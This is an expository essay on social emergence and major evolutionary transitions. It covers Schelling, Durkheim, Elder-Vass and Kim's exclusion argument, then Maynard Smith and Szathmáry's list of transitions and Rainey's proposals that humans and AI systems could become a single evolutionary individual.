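Schelling's model shows that a marked social pattern need not reflect anyone's wishes. That supports Durkheim's view that a collective state differs from the sum of individual desires, but no collective force is needed to produce the pattern. The model does not explain why American cities are segregated. Schelling set aside organised discrimination and differences in income, and said that on some grounds his mechanism might rank only third, behind them. The statistician Cosma Shalizi, in *The Schelling Model* (2012), calls the model beautiful but says it has nothing to do with the origins of racial segregation as Americans have practised it.

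Schelling's counters respond only to their neighbours, whereas Durkheim's citizens respond to rules that they attribute to the whole group. This distinction matters to the biologist Jessica Flack, who proposes in *Coarse-graining as a downward causation mechanism* (2017) to speak of downward causation, the influence of a whole on its parts, when the parts adjust their behaviour to their estimates of the state of the whole. House-hunters who consult a map of the town's districts would meet this condition, and so would a debtor who pays because he expects a court to enforce the debt. An individualist can accept all this and point out that the estimates are in people's heads.

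### Why nobody can restate money person by person

The strongest reply to the individualist starts from the fact that the same social thing can exist in very different forms. Money has been shells, coins, paper notes and entries in a bank's records. A court may be a village elder or nine judges. Philosophers call this multiple realisation. Jerry Fodor used it in 1974 to argue that sciences such as economics and psychology do not reduce to physics, and R. Keith Sawyer applied the argument to society in articles and his book *Social Emergence* (2005).

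Let $S$ be a social kind such as money, and let $P_1$, $P_2$ and so on be the arrangements of people that would amount to it:

$$S \leftrightarrow P_1 \lor P_2 \lor P_3 \lor \dots$$

Suppose economists find a law about money, such as that people spend debased coins and hoard good ones. To restate it as a law about individuals, someone would have to replace "money" with a list of every combination of individual attitudes and actions that could make something money. The list has no end, because people can always devise another kind of money, and its entries may have nothing in common that a psychologist would recognise. Fodor's followers call such a list a wild disjunction. The law would become an endless series of separate statements about Venetian merchants, Pacific islanders and users of banking apps, and would no longer express what these cases have in common.

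Sawyer concluded that only individuals exist, but that social properties and the laws about them can be irreducible. This position, nonreductive individualism, still resembles Durkheim's in allowing social properties to affect people.

Multiple realisation probably does not support so strong a conclusion. The British sociologist Dave Elder-Vass denies that the social properties Sawyer discusses are wildly disjunctive. The elder and the nine judges have something in common, since in both cases the people involved treat someone's decision as settling a dispute. Wilson (2024), in *Replies*, objects more generally that a reductionist can identify the higher-level property with the whole list of its realisers, so multiple realisation alone does not prove emergence.

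Schelling's board supports the same conclusion. In an enormous number of arrangements, at least three-quarters of neighbours are alike, so "segregated" is a multiply realised property. The word is useful because an observer can use it to compare boards without listing squares. But in every case, the rule for individuals explains how the board became segregated. Multiple realisation is a good reason to keep social concepts, but no reason to think that society does anything its members do not.

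### Kim's exclusion argument

The philosopher Jaegwon Kim devised his exclusion argument for the relation between mind and brain, and critics of Sawyer have turned it on society. Applied to a court, it runs as follows:

1. A court's order always consists in certain people doing certain things.
2. What those people do, in their circumstances, is enough to cause what happens next.
3. An event does not normally have two separate sufficient causes. Two marksmen may hit a target at the same instant, but this is a coincidence and cannot be how causes work in general.
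4. The court's order, as something distinct from what the people do, therefore causes nothing.

When a bailiff takes away a debtor's car, a judge has signed an order, a clerk has sent it on, and the bailiff has read it and driven to the house. These actions seem to explain the seizure fully, leaving nothing for "the court" to cause. The sociologist Jens Greve argues in *Emergence in Sociology* (2012) that Sawyer cannot answer this objection, and that Fodor's argument fits ordinary individualism better than it fits Sawyer's version.

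The first step is open to doubt. The philosopher Brian Epstein, whose view Little sets out in *Supervenience and the social* (Understanding Society, 2015), argues that social facts depend on more than facts about individuals and their physical surroundings. For example, two people may hold banknotes that look and feel the same, and think the same things about them, while one note is a forgery because of where someone printed it years ago. But this only widens the base to include history and objects, and Kim's question would then arise for the wider base.

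A larger difficulty for the individualist is that the argument also applies to individuals. The philosopher James Ladyman treats it as a problem for every science above fundamental physics. The judge's decision consists in the activity of nerve cells, which consists in the behaviour of molecules. If courts cause nothing because people produce all their effects, then people cause nothing either, because molecules produce all of theirs. An individualist who wants to count beliefs and choices as real causes needs a reply to this argument, and someone who defends courts as causes may be able to use the same reply.

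### Elder-Vass's answer from relations

Elder-Vass traces a group's powers to the relations between its members. On his account, a whole has an emergent property when its parts would not have that property without the relations that make them into that kind of whole. *Normative institutions*, a chapter of *The Causal Power of Social Structures* (Elder-Vass, 2010), applies this to norm circles, his term for groups whose members uphold a norm and hold one another to it.

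When someone pushes into a queue at a bus stop, the third person in line objects more readily because she expects the others to back her. The intruder feels the pressure of a group and not just of one stranger. If the same people were scattered along the street, nobody would have a place in line, so nobody would object. Carrigan (2011), in *Dave Elder-Vass on Normativity*, quotes the book's claim that norm circles influence their members "by virtue of the ways in which those members interact in them". This explains the external constraint that Durkheim noticed and does not require a collective mind.

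Elder-Vass replies to the exclusion argument that people *together with their relations* are the group. Explaining a queue's power by the people in it and their relations to one another therefore redescribes the queue in more detail and doesn't identify a rival cause. He calls this the redescription principle.

The philosopher Tobias Hansson Wahlberg objected in *Elder-Vass on the Causal Power of Social Structures* (Hansson Wahlberg, 2013). In *Redescription, reduction, and emergence*, Elder-Vass (2014) answered that Hansson Wahlberg had misunderstood the principle and had assumed, without justification, that only individuals have such powers. He added that a social object is composed of its interrelated members and has the same causal capacities as they do, but is not identical with them. Hansson Wahlberg replied that if the queue is distinct from the related people and can do nothing that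 they cannot, it is redundant. The objection is sound as far as it goes, and the easiest answer is to say that the queue is the people in those relations, which would let Elder-Vass keep the powers and give up the extra object.

The two philosophers make the same predictions about how a queue will behave, so observing queues cannot settle the matter. Evidence for Durkheim's stronger view would be a group whose behaviour remained unexplained after a full account of its members, their relations and their circumstances. Elder-Vass does not claim to have found such a group. According to Little's summary in *structures and structuration* (Understanding Society, 2011), Elder-Vass holds that any power of a social structure must be explainable by mechanisms that involve individuals and their relations.

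### What kind of level society is

Durkheim and Kroeber treat society as a level in a strong sense, with forces or principles that psychology cannot explain. Sapir treats it as a distinct subject with a history that nobody could deduce, but not as a new kind of thing. Individualists can accept that languages and markets have regularities, as gliders do in the Game of Life, and still insist that all of them can be explained in terms of people. Sawyer argues that these regularities belong to society alone and cannot be translated into those terms. Elder-Vass treats society as a level of organised wholes, which are more than collections of people in the way that a molecule is more than a heap of atoms. Kim's argument implies that society is only a convenient way of talking, but it probably implies the same about minds and living cells.

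All of these views, except perhaps the last, let society pass the test of regularities. Elder-Vass's account, minus the redundant object, seems the best supported because it explains the constraint Durkheim described without needing a force that nobody has detected. It makes society weakly emergent, which is all the first of the three claims requires. Culture also has a separate channel for passing on information, as Kroeber's contrast between fur and houses illustrates. None of this shows that natural selection can act on a society as a unit.

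### Whether the members have to be human

Schelling wrote that the "people" in his model were really "items or counters or units of some sort". Patterns like those in his model will appear among any agents that follow such rules, including AI agents. The argument from multiple realisation also applies to AI. If a court can consist of indefinitely many arrangements of people, it is hard to see why replacing a clerk with an AI system should stop it from being a court.

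Kroeber thought animals had no culture because tradition could not be written on them in a lasting way, just as nobody can write on porridge. His condition concerns what an agent can learn and keep, not its biology. An AI agent that picks up a practice from another agent, retains it and passes it on would meet this condition, and groups of AI agents have already settled on shared conventions in experiments. Sapir's account is more demanding, because he thought social inheritance depended on the growth of self-consciousness.

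It is less clear whether AI agents could have norms than whether they could form patterns. Durkheim's constraint works on people who mind laughter and punishment, and a system that loses nothing from disapproval would feel no such pressure. Elder-Vass (2015), in *Collective intentionality and causal powers*, argues that norm circles depend on a minimal form of collective intentionality, an attitude that members hold as a group, while some other social powers do not. On that view, AI agents could move market prices without sharing any attitude, but they would form a norm circle only if they could share one. The sociology doesn't settle whether behaving exactly as if they shared one would be enough, which is a question about minds.

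If social structure needs only interacting agents that learn from one another, then AI agents can join human societies or form their own. This counts against treating them as the next level, because a society of AI agents would be a new example of a level that already exists. A currency that only AI agents used, for example, would still be a currency, with the same patterns of hoarding and spending.

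## Maynard Smith and Szathmáry: human society as a major evolutionary transition

Durkheim asked whether society has regularities of its own. Evolutionary biologists ask whether it passes on information in a new way, and whether its members have become parts of a larger unit that natural selection can act on. Maynard Smith and Szathmáry treated human society from this angle in *The Major Transitions in Evolution* (1995), a book about how some lines of living things became more complex. Their list, which *Early evolution without a tree of life* reproduces, has eight steps:

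| From | To | What was new |
|---|---|---|
| Replicating molecules | Molecules in compartments | Molecules that help one another stay together |
| Independent genes | Chromosomes | Linked genes are copied together |
| RNA | DNA and protein | DNA stores information and proteins do the cell's work |
| Prokaryotes (simple cells such as bacteria) | Eukaryotes (cells with a nucleus) | Some cells live permanently inside others |
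| Asexual populations | Sexual populations | Offspring combine the genes of two parents |
| Protists (single-celled eukaryotes) | Animals, plants and fungi | Cells specialise within a body |
| Solitary individuals | Colonies, such as those of ants | Some members raise young that are not their own |
| Primate societies | Human societies | Language |

RNA is a chemical relative of DNA. Most biologists think that in early life it both stored information and did the work that proteins do now.

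### The two marks of a transition

Maynard Smith and Szathmáry recognised a major transition by two features. One is a new way of storing and passing on information. The other is that units which could once replicate alone can afterwards replicate only as parts of a larger unit. For example, mitochondria, which supply our cells with energy, descend from free-living bacteria but can now multiply only inside a cell.

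Some steps on the list fit one mark much better than the other. The change from RNA to DNA and protein altered how cells store information, but it is hard to name independent creatures that became parts of a larger one. In an ant colony, the striking change is the loss of independence. Szathmáry writes in *Toward major evolutionary transitions theory 2.0* (2015) that nobody ever claimed that every transition has all the common features. He quotes the biologist David Queller, who likened the theory to two books in one, "The Acquisition of Inheritance Characteristics" and "Cooperators since Life Began". Szathmáry thinks the combination is a strength, because anything that evolves by natural selection has to both multiply and inherit.

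### Language as a new form of inheritance

Human society clearly meets the information criterion. Other animals also learn from one another. Young chimpanzees, for example, learn to fish for ants with sticks by watching adults. But imitation can pass on only a small stock of behaviours. Szathmáry calls this limited heredity and contrasts it with unlimited heredity, in which the number of possible messages far exceeds the number of individuals who could ever carry them.

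Genes reach that range by arranging four chemical letters in long strings, and language does it by arranging words. With a vocabulary of only 1,000 words, the number of possible ten-word strings is

$$1000^{10} = 10^{30}$$

Even if only one string in a trillion made sense, there would be $10^{18}$ sentences, or about ten million for each of the roughly 100 billion people who have ever lived.

People also came to depend on this second inheritance. *The origins of human cumulative culture* suggests that the skills of early human groups eventually outgrew what any one person could master, so specialists had to rely on one another. Unlike DNA, which replaced RNA as the store of hereditary information in cells, language did not replace the older system, and a child inherits both genes and a culture.

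### Whether a human society is an individual

The independence mark is much harder to meet. West, Fisher and colleagues (2015), in *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality*, consider only transitions that produce a new kind of individual, so they leave out the genetic code, sex and language. They require that the members depend on one another so much that they can replicate only as part of the group, and that there is so little conflict among them that the group behaves like a single organism trying to maximise its own reproduction.

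The condition about conflict follows from a calculation about relatives. Suppose an animal can give up $C$ offspring of its own to help another raise $B$ more. If $r_o$ is its genetic relatedness to its own offspring and $r_h$ its relatedness to the offspring it helps, natural selection favours helping when

$$r_h B > r_o C$$

Suppose an animal can give up one offspring so that its group raises three more. If its parents mate only with each other, the extra young are its full siblings, to which it is as closely related as to its own offspring ($r_h = r_o = 1/2$). Natural selection then favours helping, since 3/2 is more than 1/2, and does so whenever the group gains. If the extra young are cousins ($r_h = 1/8$), selection does not favour helping, because 3/8 is less than 1/2. The group would still gain two offspring, so its interests conflict with the animal's. In a body whose cells all descend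 from one cell, every $r$ is 1 and this conflict disappears.

West and colleagues judge that humans have not made the transition and that human societies fail both conditions, dependence between members and little conflict within the group. Several other species fail only one. Colonies of *Melipona* bees meet the dependence condition, but 5 to 14 per cent of individuals compete wastefully to become queens. Some social aphids have little conflict, but their queens can breed without the soldiers.

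Most city dwellers would soon starve without farmers and shops, but West and colleagues point out that all organisms depend on others in this loose sense. A male lion needs a lioness to mate with, zebras to eat and grass to feed the zebras. The relevant test is whether breaking up a particular group would stop its members from reproducing. People can leave one country and raise children in another, but no honeybee worker can do anything comparable.

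Wilmsen and Kost (2026), in *A New Classification Framework to Understand Evolutionary Transitions in Individuality*, give a test for whether parts and wholes have become one line of descent. If the parts always pass together from one generation to the next, their family trees should match, as those of pea aphids and the bacteria inside their cells do. Human genes and cultures often have different family trees. Hungarian, for example, is related to Finnish and not to the languages around it, although most Hungarians are genetically similar to their neighbours.

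West and colleagues consider the human case open and list the effects of cultural evolution in humans among the topics their approach has yet to explore.

### Szathmáry's revision

Szathmáry's 2015 list has seven transitions. He treats chromosomes as part of the origin of the first cells and adds the origin of plastids, the bodies that capture light in plant cells. He removes sex because a mating pair does not become part of anything larger or, as a unit, give rise to further mating pairs. "Societies with natural language" remains the last step.

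He divides that step into phases. It began with scavenging in the face of dangerous rivals, which he connects with the first words. Then grandmothers helped raise children and people used a simpler form of language, followed by full grammar and competition between groups with different customs. Under individuality, he lists large-scale cooperation among unrelated people, based on a negotiated division of labour.

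That entry describes how people work together, whereas the entry for multicellular life describes something that also reproduces as a whole. Szathmáry's reason for removing sex therefore raises the question of whether societies reproduce as wholes. A Greek city that founded a colony overseas came close to reproducing, since the settlers took its cults and customs with them. But many societies leave no such offspring, and most have merged, split and borrowed from their neighbours.

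Biologists distinguish two kinds of selection between groups. In the weak kind, a group's success is measured by its number of people. For example, a village of 100 people with good rules for sharing water might grow to 150 while a neighbouring village of 100 without such rules shrinks to 80. In the other kind, success is measured by the number of new groups, as when the first village founds two more villages with the same rules and its neighbour founds none. Szathmáry, following the philosopher Samir Okasha, links major transitions to the shift from the first kind to the second. In the human case, the failing village can also copy its neighbour's rules, which then spread without any village reproducing.

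### Waring and Wood: culture as the driver

Timothy Waring and Zachary Wood of the University of Maine have made one of the most direct cases that a transition in individuality is under way. In *Long-term gene–culture coevolution and the human evolutionary transition* (2021), they reviewed research on how genes and culture have shaped one another and concluded that culture can adapt people to their circumstances faster than genes can, and that its role is growing. They developed the argument in *Cultural inheritance is driving a transition in human evolution* (2025).

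Part of their evidence is that culture now solves problems before genes have time to respond. Another species may gradually become resistant to a new disease as the survivors reproduce, whereas people can develop a vaccine within a few years. Glasses and caesarean sections let people live well and have children despite traits that natural selection might once have made rarer.

Waring and Wood then argue that these solutions belong to groups. A vaccine requires laboratories, schools, hospitals and governments, which no individual could maintain alone. The more a person's life depends on such things, the more it matters which group the person belongs to. They therefore think that a transition in inheritance, from genes to culture, brings a transition in individuality, from the single person to the cultural group. *Evolution and sustainability* mentions a similar proposal in recent research,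 that human evolution is a partial or ongoing transition in both inheritance and individuality.

The evidence that culture often acts faster than genes is strong, but the inference from this to group individuality is weaker. When surgery saves a mother and baby, it weakens selection against difficult births but does not transfer selection to the hospital or the country. The mother still reproduces as an individual. Useful practices also tend to spread because other groups adopt them, as the second village adopted the rules for sharing water. A person can also belong to a nation, a church and a company at the same time, while a cell belongs to only one body.

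Other writers disagree about how closely societies resemble organisms. *Human socio-cultural evolution in light of evolutionary transitions* (2023), by Carmel, Shavit and colleagues including Szathmáry, describes proposals that society may be, or may become, a level that dominates its members as an organism dominates its cells. *The economic superorganism in the complexity of evolution* places the change at the start of grain farming, which it compares with the fungus farming of ants and termites. *Major transitions in sociocultural evolution* (2025) defends the view that human history may involve major transitions but not transitions in individuality. That is the most reasonable position on the evidence so far. It accepts language as a new form of inheritance without requiring societies to be organisms.

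### Digital information and the information mark

If a new way of storing and copying information is enough for a major transition, we don't need to decide whether societies are individuals. But computers may then qualify too. Michael Gillings, Martin Hilbert and Darrell Kemp made this argument in *Information in the Biosphere* (2016), which places digital technology in a sequence with RNA, DNA, multicellular life and language, and compares the amounts of information that organisms and machines hold.

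DNA has four letters, so one byte of computer storage can hold four of them. There were about 7.2 billion people, each with about 6.2 billion letters of DNA. One genome for each person would therefore take up

$$\frac{7.2 \times 10^{9} \times 6.2 \times 10^{9}}{4} \approx 1.1 \times 10^{19} \text{ bytes}$$

| Store of information | Approximate size in bytes |
|---|---|
| One genome for every living person | 10¹⁹ |
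| All digital storage in 2014 | 5 × 10²¹ |
| All the DNA in all the cells on Earth | 1.3 × 10³⁷ |

Digital storage was thus already about 500 times larger than the first figure. Gillings, Hilbert and Kemp estimated that it would match all the DNA on Earth in about 110 years if it kept growing by 30 to 38 per cent a year. That estimate fits growth of 38 per cent, but at 30 per cent it would take about 135 years.

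Growth at this rate would also run into physical limits. A 30-terabyte hard disk weighs about 700 grams. Enough of these disks to hold as much data as all the DNA on Earth would weigh about four times as much as the Moon. The forecast can therefore only come true if storage becomes far denser.

The totals also count copies. Nearly every cell in a person's body holds the same genome, any two people's genomes are almost identical, and millions of devices may hold the same film. So the totals measure how much space the information takes up. They are a poor guide to how much distinct information there is, and they don't show whether natural selection acts on it.

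Gillings, Hilbert and Kemp also argued that computers can copy information almost perfectly and recombine it without limit, and that AI programs can act on it, much as a body uses its genes. They thought biological and digital information might come to compete through natural selection, or might combine into a larger superorganism with little conflict between its parts.

If a new way of storing information were enough, writing would belong on the list too. Unlike speech alone, it lets people pass messages to readers not yet born. But digital storage overtook older forms very quickly. Turney (2018), in *Conditions for Major Transitions in Biological and Cultural Evolution*, cites Hilbert's estimates that the world held more digital than analogue information from 2002, and that 97 per cent of stored information was digital by 2007.

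Later work has looked beyond data storage. *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI* (2023) considers whether humans and AI could form a new unit of selection, and other work has considered AI that evolves by natural selection. These proposals are attempts to describe a system that would meet the independence criterion or undergo the selection that a large store of data lacks.

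### Why the list does not predict another transition

Maynard Smith and Szathmáry worked backwards from the living things that exist now, so their list of major transitions shares a weakness with Alexander's levels as a basis for prediction.

The number of transitions depends on who is dividing the history, as with Dempsey's four levels and Morowitz's 28 emergences. Szathmáry reduced the original eight transitions to seven. Gabora and Smith (2018), in *Two Cognitive Transitions Underlying the Capacity for Cultural Evolution*, find two transitions in human thinking alone, the first more than two million years ago and the second some time after 200,000 years ago. Turney uses the original eight, with language as a "super transition" between biology and culture, and adds seven more in the history of human societies. Forecasters could find transitions speeding up at quite different rates depending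 on which list they choose.

The steps belong to different branches of life and do not form a single line leading to humans. Ant colonies come just before human societies on the 1995 list, but humans did not evolve from ants or from any other animal that lived in such colonies. Multicellular life arose separately more than twenty times.

For this reason, Mills, Macalady and colleagues (2024) warn in *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life* against using the list of major transitions to identify hard steps. The hard-steps model goes back to the physicist Brandon Carter, who argued in 1983 that human-like observers could evolve only through one or more very improbable steps. Later writers proposed candidates for these steps, and some took them from the list. Mills and colleagues call this a "category error", because the list was never meant to show what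 human intelligence requires. It covers social insects, which play no part in human ancestry, and leaves out oxygen-producing photosynthesis, a common candidate for a hard step.

Maynard Smith and Szathmáry's warning about the past applies equally to anyone who extends their list of major transitions to superintelligence. If those transitions were not milestones on the way to human intelligence, they can't show that greater intelligence is the next one.

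Szathmáry offers a simple alternative to the idea that life is driven towards complexity. Living things cannot be simpler than some minimum. If life starts at that minimum and its complexity changes at random, the average will rise because complexity cannot fall any lower. He presents this as the default explanation against which to test others, and he thinks the major transitions may have added to the increase.

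He also names "limited transitions", which have the features of a major transition but have not led to a great variety of descendants. Examples include lichens, in which fungi live together with algae, and the supercolonies of some ants. He suggests that some of these may still diversify over the coming billions of years. If he is right, the next major transition could happen among lichens, without involving people or machines.

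The choice of transitions can also reflect human vanity. In *Transitions in cognitive evolution*, Barron, Halina and Klein (2023) discuss similar lists for the evolution of minds and warn against choosing changes because they seem striking to us, particularly those that make humans unique. They add that evolution does not look ahead. Language is very useful once everyone has it, but that cannot explain why the first speakers began to use it. A forecast of the next transition likewise has to identify what would favour each early stage, not just the benefits of the finished result.

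### What conditions make a transition possible

A better forecast would start from the conditions under which transitions happen, some of which West and colleagues have found. Organisms that can live only in multicellular form have evolved only where cells stay together after dividing. Colonies that depend on a division between breeders and helpers have evolved only where offspring stayed with parents who reproduced asexually or mated with a single partner for life. These patterns help identify poor candidates for a transition, such as birds that cooperate but mate with several partners. Human societies also look like poor candidates, since people join them through marriage, migration and conquest.

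A general theory of major transitions would have to cover more than cells and animal colonies. According to *Thermodynamics of evolution and the origin of life*, no coherent mathematical theory of these transitions exists yet. The paper proposes treating them like phase transitions in physics, such as the freezing of water. A population would pass to a higher level of organisation when certain measurable quantities reached a critical point.

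Turney takes a simpler approach. He argues that the usual account of natural selection cannot explain how separate cells became an animal, because it assumes that the individuals stay at the same level throughout. He therefore proposes five conditions that apply to biology and culture alike:

1. **Reproduction.** New things arise from one parent or from several similar ones.
2. **Fission and fusion.** Things can split into parts or combine into a larger whole, which may add a new level.
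3. **Differential fitness.** Some variants leave more offspring than others.
4. **Cooperation.** Some mechanism makes the parts give up some of their own success for the sake of the whole.
5. **Heritable variation.** Changes pass to later generations, including changes in how things reproduce, combine and cooperate.

The origin of eukaryotes fits these conditions well. One cell fused with another by taking it in, and the cell it took in became the mitochondria. Both gained, because the mitochondria supplied energy and the host supplied proteins. Some of the mitochondria's genes later moved into the host's DNA, which made it harder for the partners to separate.

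Turney then applies the conditions to seven changes in human society, which he takes from the sociologists Patrick Nolan and Gerhard Lenski: the domestication of plants and of animals, the use of copper and bronze, the plough, iron, fossil fuels, and information technology. Farming, for example, supported larger settlements with specialised occupations. A bead maker who relies on others for food has a reason to cooperate with them. Turney also describes farming as a fusion of plants and people. He concludes that the five conditions can account for all the transitions he considers.

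The comparison fits societies less well than cells. Nothing merged when farmers began to use ploughs, except in the sense that the extra food supported a larger society. Turney also uses only examples in which a transition occurred. To find out how much his conditions explain, he would need to look for cases that met them without a transition. Wolf packs may be one, since they breed, divide, sometimes accept outsiders and hunt together, but have not become larger individuals.

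Turney says he is looking for conditions that make transitions possible rather than probable. Even if AI systems met all five, it would not follow that a transition was likely or would come soon.

Turney proposed a computer simulation as the next step, and in 2020 he published one in *Symbiosis Promotes Fitness Improvements in the Game of Life*. Patterns competed in a two-player version of Conway's game, and the winners had more descendants. When he also allowed a small amount of fusion between patterns, the population became significantly fitter. But he had written fusion into the program as an operation outside the game, so it did not have to arise from the game itself. The simulation therefore measures how much fusion helps once it is available, but a forecast would also require an estimate of how often fusion arises.

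## Rainey: humans and AI as one evolutionary individual

Paul Rainey, an evolutionary biologist and a director at the Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology, argues that a new evolutionary individual can begin in nature with outside help, much as Turney's simulated patterns did. He thinks similar help could join people and their AI systems into one such individual. He first made this case in 2023, in *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI*, and has since developed it further.

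Rainey uses Queller's distinction between two kinds of transition. In a fraternal transition the parts are of the same kind, like the cells of an animal body. In an egalitarian transition they are of different kinds, as when the first eukaryotic cell arose from a bacterium and an archaeon, a single-celled organism that looks like a bacterium but belongs to a separate branch of life.

The two kinds pose different problems. If the parts are alike, a new group can easily be expected to resemble the old one, and the hard part is explaining how groups came to reproduce at all. If the parts differ, each can already reproduce, and the hard part is explaining why the same partners stay together from one generation to the next. A union of people and AI would be of this second kind, called egalitarian.

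### Reeds in a pond

Natural selection can act on groups only if they vary, reproduce and pass on their traits. This makes the origin of group reproduction hard to explain. It is a complicated trait, and biologists usually explain such traits by natural selection, but selection among groups cannot begin until groups already reproduce. Rainey (2023), in an essay for the magazine *Max Planck Research*, calls this a "chicken and egg" problem.

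His answer is ecological scaffolding, in which the surroundings supply the properties that the group lacks. His example is a pond full of bacteria. The bacteria use up the oxygen in the water, so they would grow much better at the surface, but there they need something to hold on to, which reeds provide. A single cell settles on each reed and its descendants form a mat around the stem. The mat grows heavier until it collapses and leaves the reed bare. A cell from another mat then drifts over and starts a new one.

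The gaps between the reeds keep the mats apart, so the mats can differ from one another. A surviving mat can leave an offspring on a bare reed, and the offspring resembles its parent because it grows from one of the parent's cells. The mats now vary, reproduce and inherit traits, even though no cell has evolved to live in a group.

Selection among mats can favour cells that would lose within a mat, where the fastest-growing cells win. Suppose a mat of fast growers collapses after ten days, while a mat of slower-growing cells, which put more of their resources into making glue, lasts thirty. If each mat founds one new mat for every ten days it survives, the mat of fast growers leaves one offspring and the mat of slow growers leaves three.

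Over many generations the mats may evolve a life cycle of their own, in which some cells build the mat and others leave to found new ones. Rainey reports that laboratory experiments with bacteria have produced such life cycles. Until the last stage, the new individual lasts only as long as the reeds do. He calls this stage endogenization, in which the group itself comes to produce the properties its surroundings once imposed.

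### The red and green bacteria

Rainey's 2023 paper includes an experiment, by Dave Rogers and Ellen McConnell, on groups whose parts differ. They used two strains of the bacterium *Pseudomonas fluorescens* that were identical except that one glowed red and the other green. An equal mixture looked yellow. They put such mixtures into 60 small wells and let them grow for 48 hours. Then they chose 30 of the 60 communities and discarded the rest. They took two samples of about 100 cells from each chosen community and used these to start 60 new ones. They repeated this for 35 cycles, or 70 days.

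In one version the researchers chose the 30 communities at random, and in the other they chose those closest to an equal mixture of red and green cells. Green cells grew faster than red ones and took over completely when the choice was random, but the mixture survived when the researchers chose by colour.

A small advantage is enough to produce the takeover. Suppose green cells leave 20 per cent more descendants than red cells in each cycle. An equal mixture would then reach a ratio of

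$$1.2^{35} \approx 590$$

green cells for every red one after 35 cycles. Most samples of 100 cells would by then contain no red cells at all, and red cells could not return, because nothing moved between wells.

Selecting communities by colour works against this. Even a perfectly mixed community does not pass on its mixture exactly, since a sample of 100 cells might contain from about 40 to 60 red ones. A community that receives extra red cells stays yellow for longer and leaves two offspring, while one in which green cells have outgrown red ones leaves none.

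The experiment shows that selection among groups can keep two kinds of organism together even when one outgrows the other, but not that they would stay together without someone selecting the groups. Rainey expects that with continued selection a mutation would eventually bind the partners, for example by making red cells stick to green ones. His evidence for this stage comes from mathematical models, in which communities evolved ways of correcting their own mix of types and kept doing so after the outside selection stopped. His argument about AI depends heavily on this stage, because without it people and AI systems would remain a unit only while someone enforced the arrangement.

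### A child who inherits an AI system

Rainey doubts that people could form something like a beehive. He imagines a state that assigns everyone to a group, forbids migration and marriage between groups, splits successful groups in two and lets the new groups replace those that fail. Selection would then act on the groups. But people gain by evading rules that work against their interests, so he thinks the chance that this system would last without enforcement is negligible.

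A partnership with AI needs much less force. People already reproduce and pass on their traits. AI systems do not, but they are easy to copy. So Rainey imagines a law that would require everyone to have a personal AI system and each child's system to receive the contents of the parents' systems.

One family's AI system might learn to get its users to bed early and to the doctor on time, while another family's learns to keep them scrolling until three in the morning. If members of the first family live longer and raise more children, copies of their system spread with them, and selection acts on people together with their AI systems. This requires no change in human DNA. In Rainey's view, people and their AI systems would depend on each other more with each generation, until the law was no longer necessary.

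He points out that some of this happens already. Parents hand old phones to their children with the apps still on them, and a child who gets a new phone often gets the parents' subscriptions too. Phones also influence whom people meet, how they travel and how they look after their health, all of which can affect how many children they have.

Rainey expects an AI system inherited from one parent to form a closer partnership than one inherited from both. He draws an analogy with mitochondria, which usually pass from only one parent. He thinks inheritance from both would let rival mitochondria compete at the child's expense. He worries more about interference from outside. A government, party or religious group could require its followers to pass on systems that steered their behaviour towards its own goals.

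One objection is that hammers also affect survival and pass from parents to children. Rainey accepts much of the comparison, but replies that a hammer hardly responds to its owner, whereas an AI system can learn from a person and change what that person does next. This is a good reason to expect people and AI to adapt to each other faster than people and hammers do. But it does not make AI different in kind from other inherited possessions, since the copying rule would have the same effect in either case.

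### Three routes to a shared lineage

The bacterium and the archaeon were separate organisms before they joined, but people made AI. Rainey (2026), in *Autogenic transitions in individuality*, therefore asks whether a lineage can produce a new component and later combine with it into a larger individual. He calls this an autogenic transition.

Most things that organisms produce never get so far. A beaver's dam outlasts the beaver but remains part of the surroundings. Transmissible cancers come closer. One dog tumour began in a single animal's cells and has since spread from dog to dog, evolving as a separate lineage. This shows that a new lineage can start inside an existing individual, but the tumour is a parasite and has not become part of how dogs reproduce.

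Rainey describes three ways in which people and AI might come together:

| Route | What happens to the AI | Does the human–AI whole reproduce? |
|---|---|---|
| AI that persists | Developers retrain and update it, but it leaves no offspring | No |
| AI that reproduces | AI systems form lineages of their own and pair up with people | Yes, if the pairing becomes reliable |
| AI that children inherit | Each child receives a system derived from the parents' | Yes, if the rule of inheritance holds |

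He thinks that today's large language models broadly fit the description of AI that persists. Retraining keeps their improvements, but they have no descendants that compete with one another. Such a system could still change human evolution. If it arranged most couples' first meetings, for instance, it would affect which people had children together. But a change of climate can also alter who survives and has children, and that does not make people and the climate one individual. People and the AI system do not reproduce as a unit, so there is no population of such units for selection to act on.

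This limits an argument Rainey made a year earlier with Michael Hochberg, an evolutionary biologist at the University of Montpellier. In *Could humans and AI become a new evolutionary individual?*, Rainey and Hochberg (2025) suggested that growing dependence between humans and AI could lead to such an individual. The extract in MindBlog's post of the same title (2025) describes an AI "diffuse in structure, nonreplicating, yet unified in function", spread through a society's institutions. In the 2026 paper, Rainey treats an AI of this kind as a scaffold, like the reeds rather than the mats. He allows for a borderline case in which institutions let people have children only in conjunction with a particular AI system, but even then the humans and AI would not reproduce as a whole.

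If AI systems formed their own lineages, their interests could diverge from those of their human partners. The same can happen in biological partnerships, and soybean plants respond by cutting the oxygen supply to root bacteria that provide too little nitrogen. Rainey expects that people and AI lineages would also need some way to punish bad partners or choose better ones.

Rainey regards AI that children inherit as the clearest candidate for an autogenic transition. He adds that it could have the same result as a partnership with independent AI lineages, since in both cases people and AI would vary, reproduce and pass on traits together.

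### Businesses copied through their AI systems

Companies may offer a quicker path than families. They vary and compete, but they seldom leave offspring that resemble them. In *A Major Evolutionary Transition in Individuality through Replicating Augmented Collective Intelligence Organisations*, Thore Schönfeldt, a researcher at the University of Vienna, attributes this to the cost of training people and moving an organisation's structure to a new place. Rainey credits him with ideas behind this part of the 2026 paper.

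A bakery owner who keeps the recipes, prices, suppliers and staff rota in her head must spend months training a manager before she can open a second shop. If an AI system holds all of this and can also train staff, she can copy the system to another town and hire ten people there. The new bakery will resemble the old one, and the bakeries whose systems work best will open the most new ones. Rainey thinks market competition could then select among combinations of business and AI. Employees would keep their jobs to the extent that they followed the routines the AI system set.

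This would not be limited by the length of a human generation. If every bakery opened another each year and none closed, one bakery would become more than a thousand in ten years.

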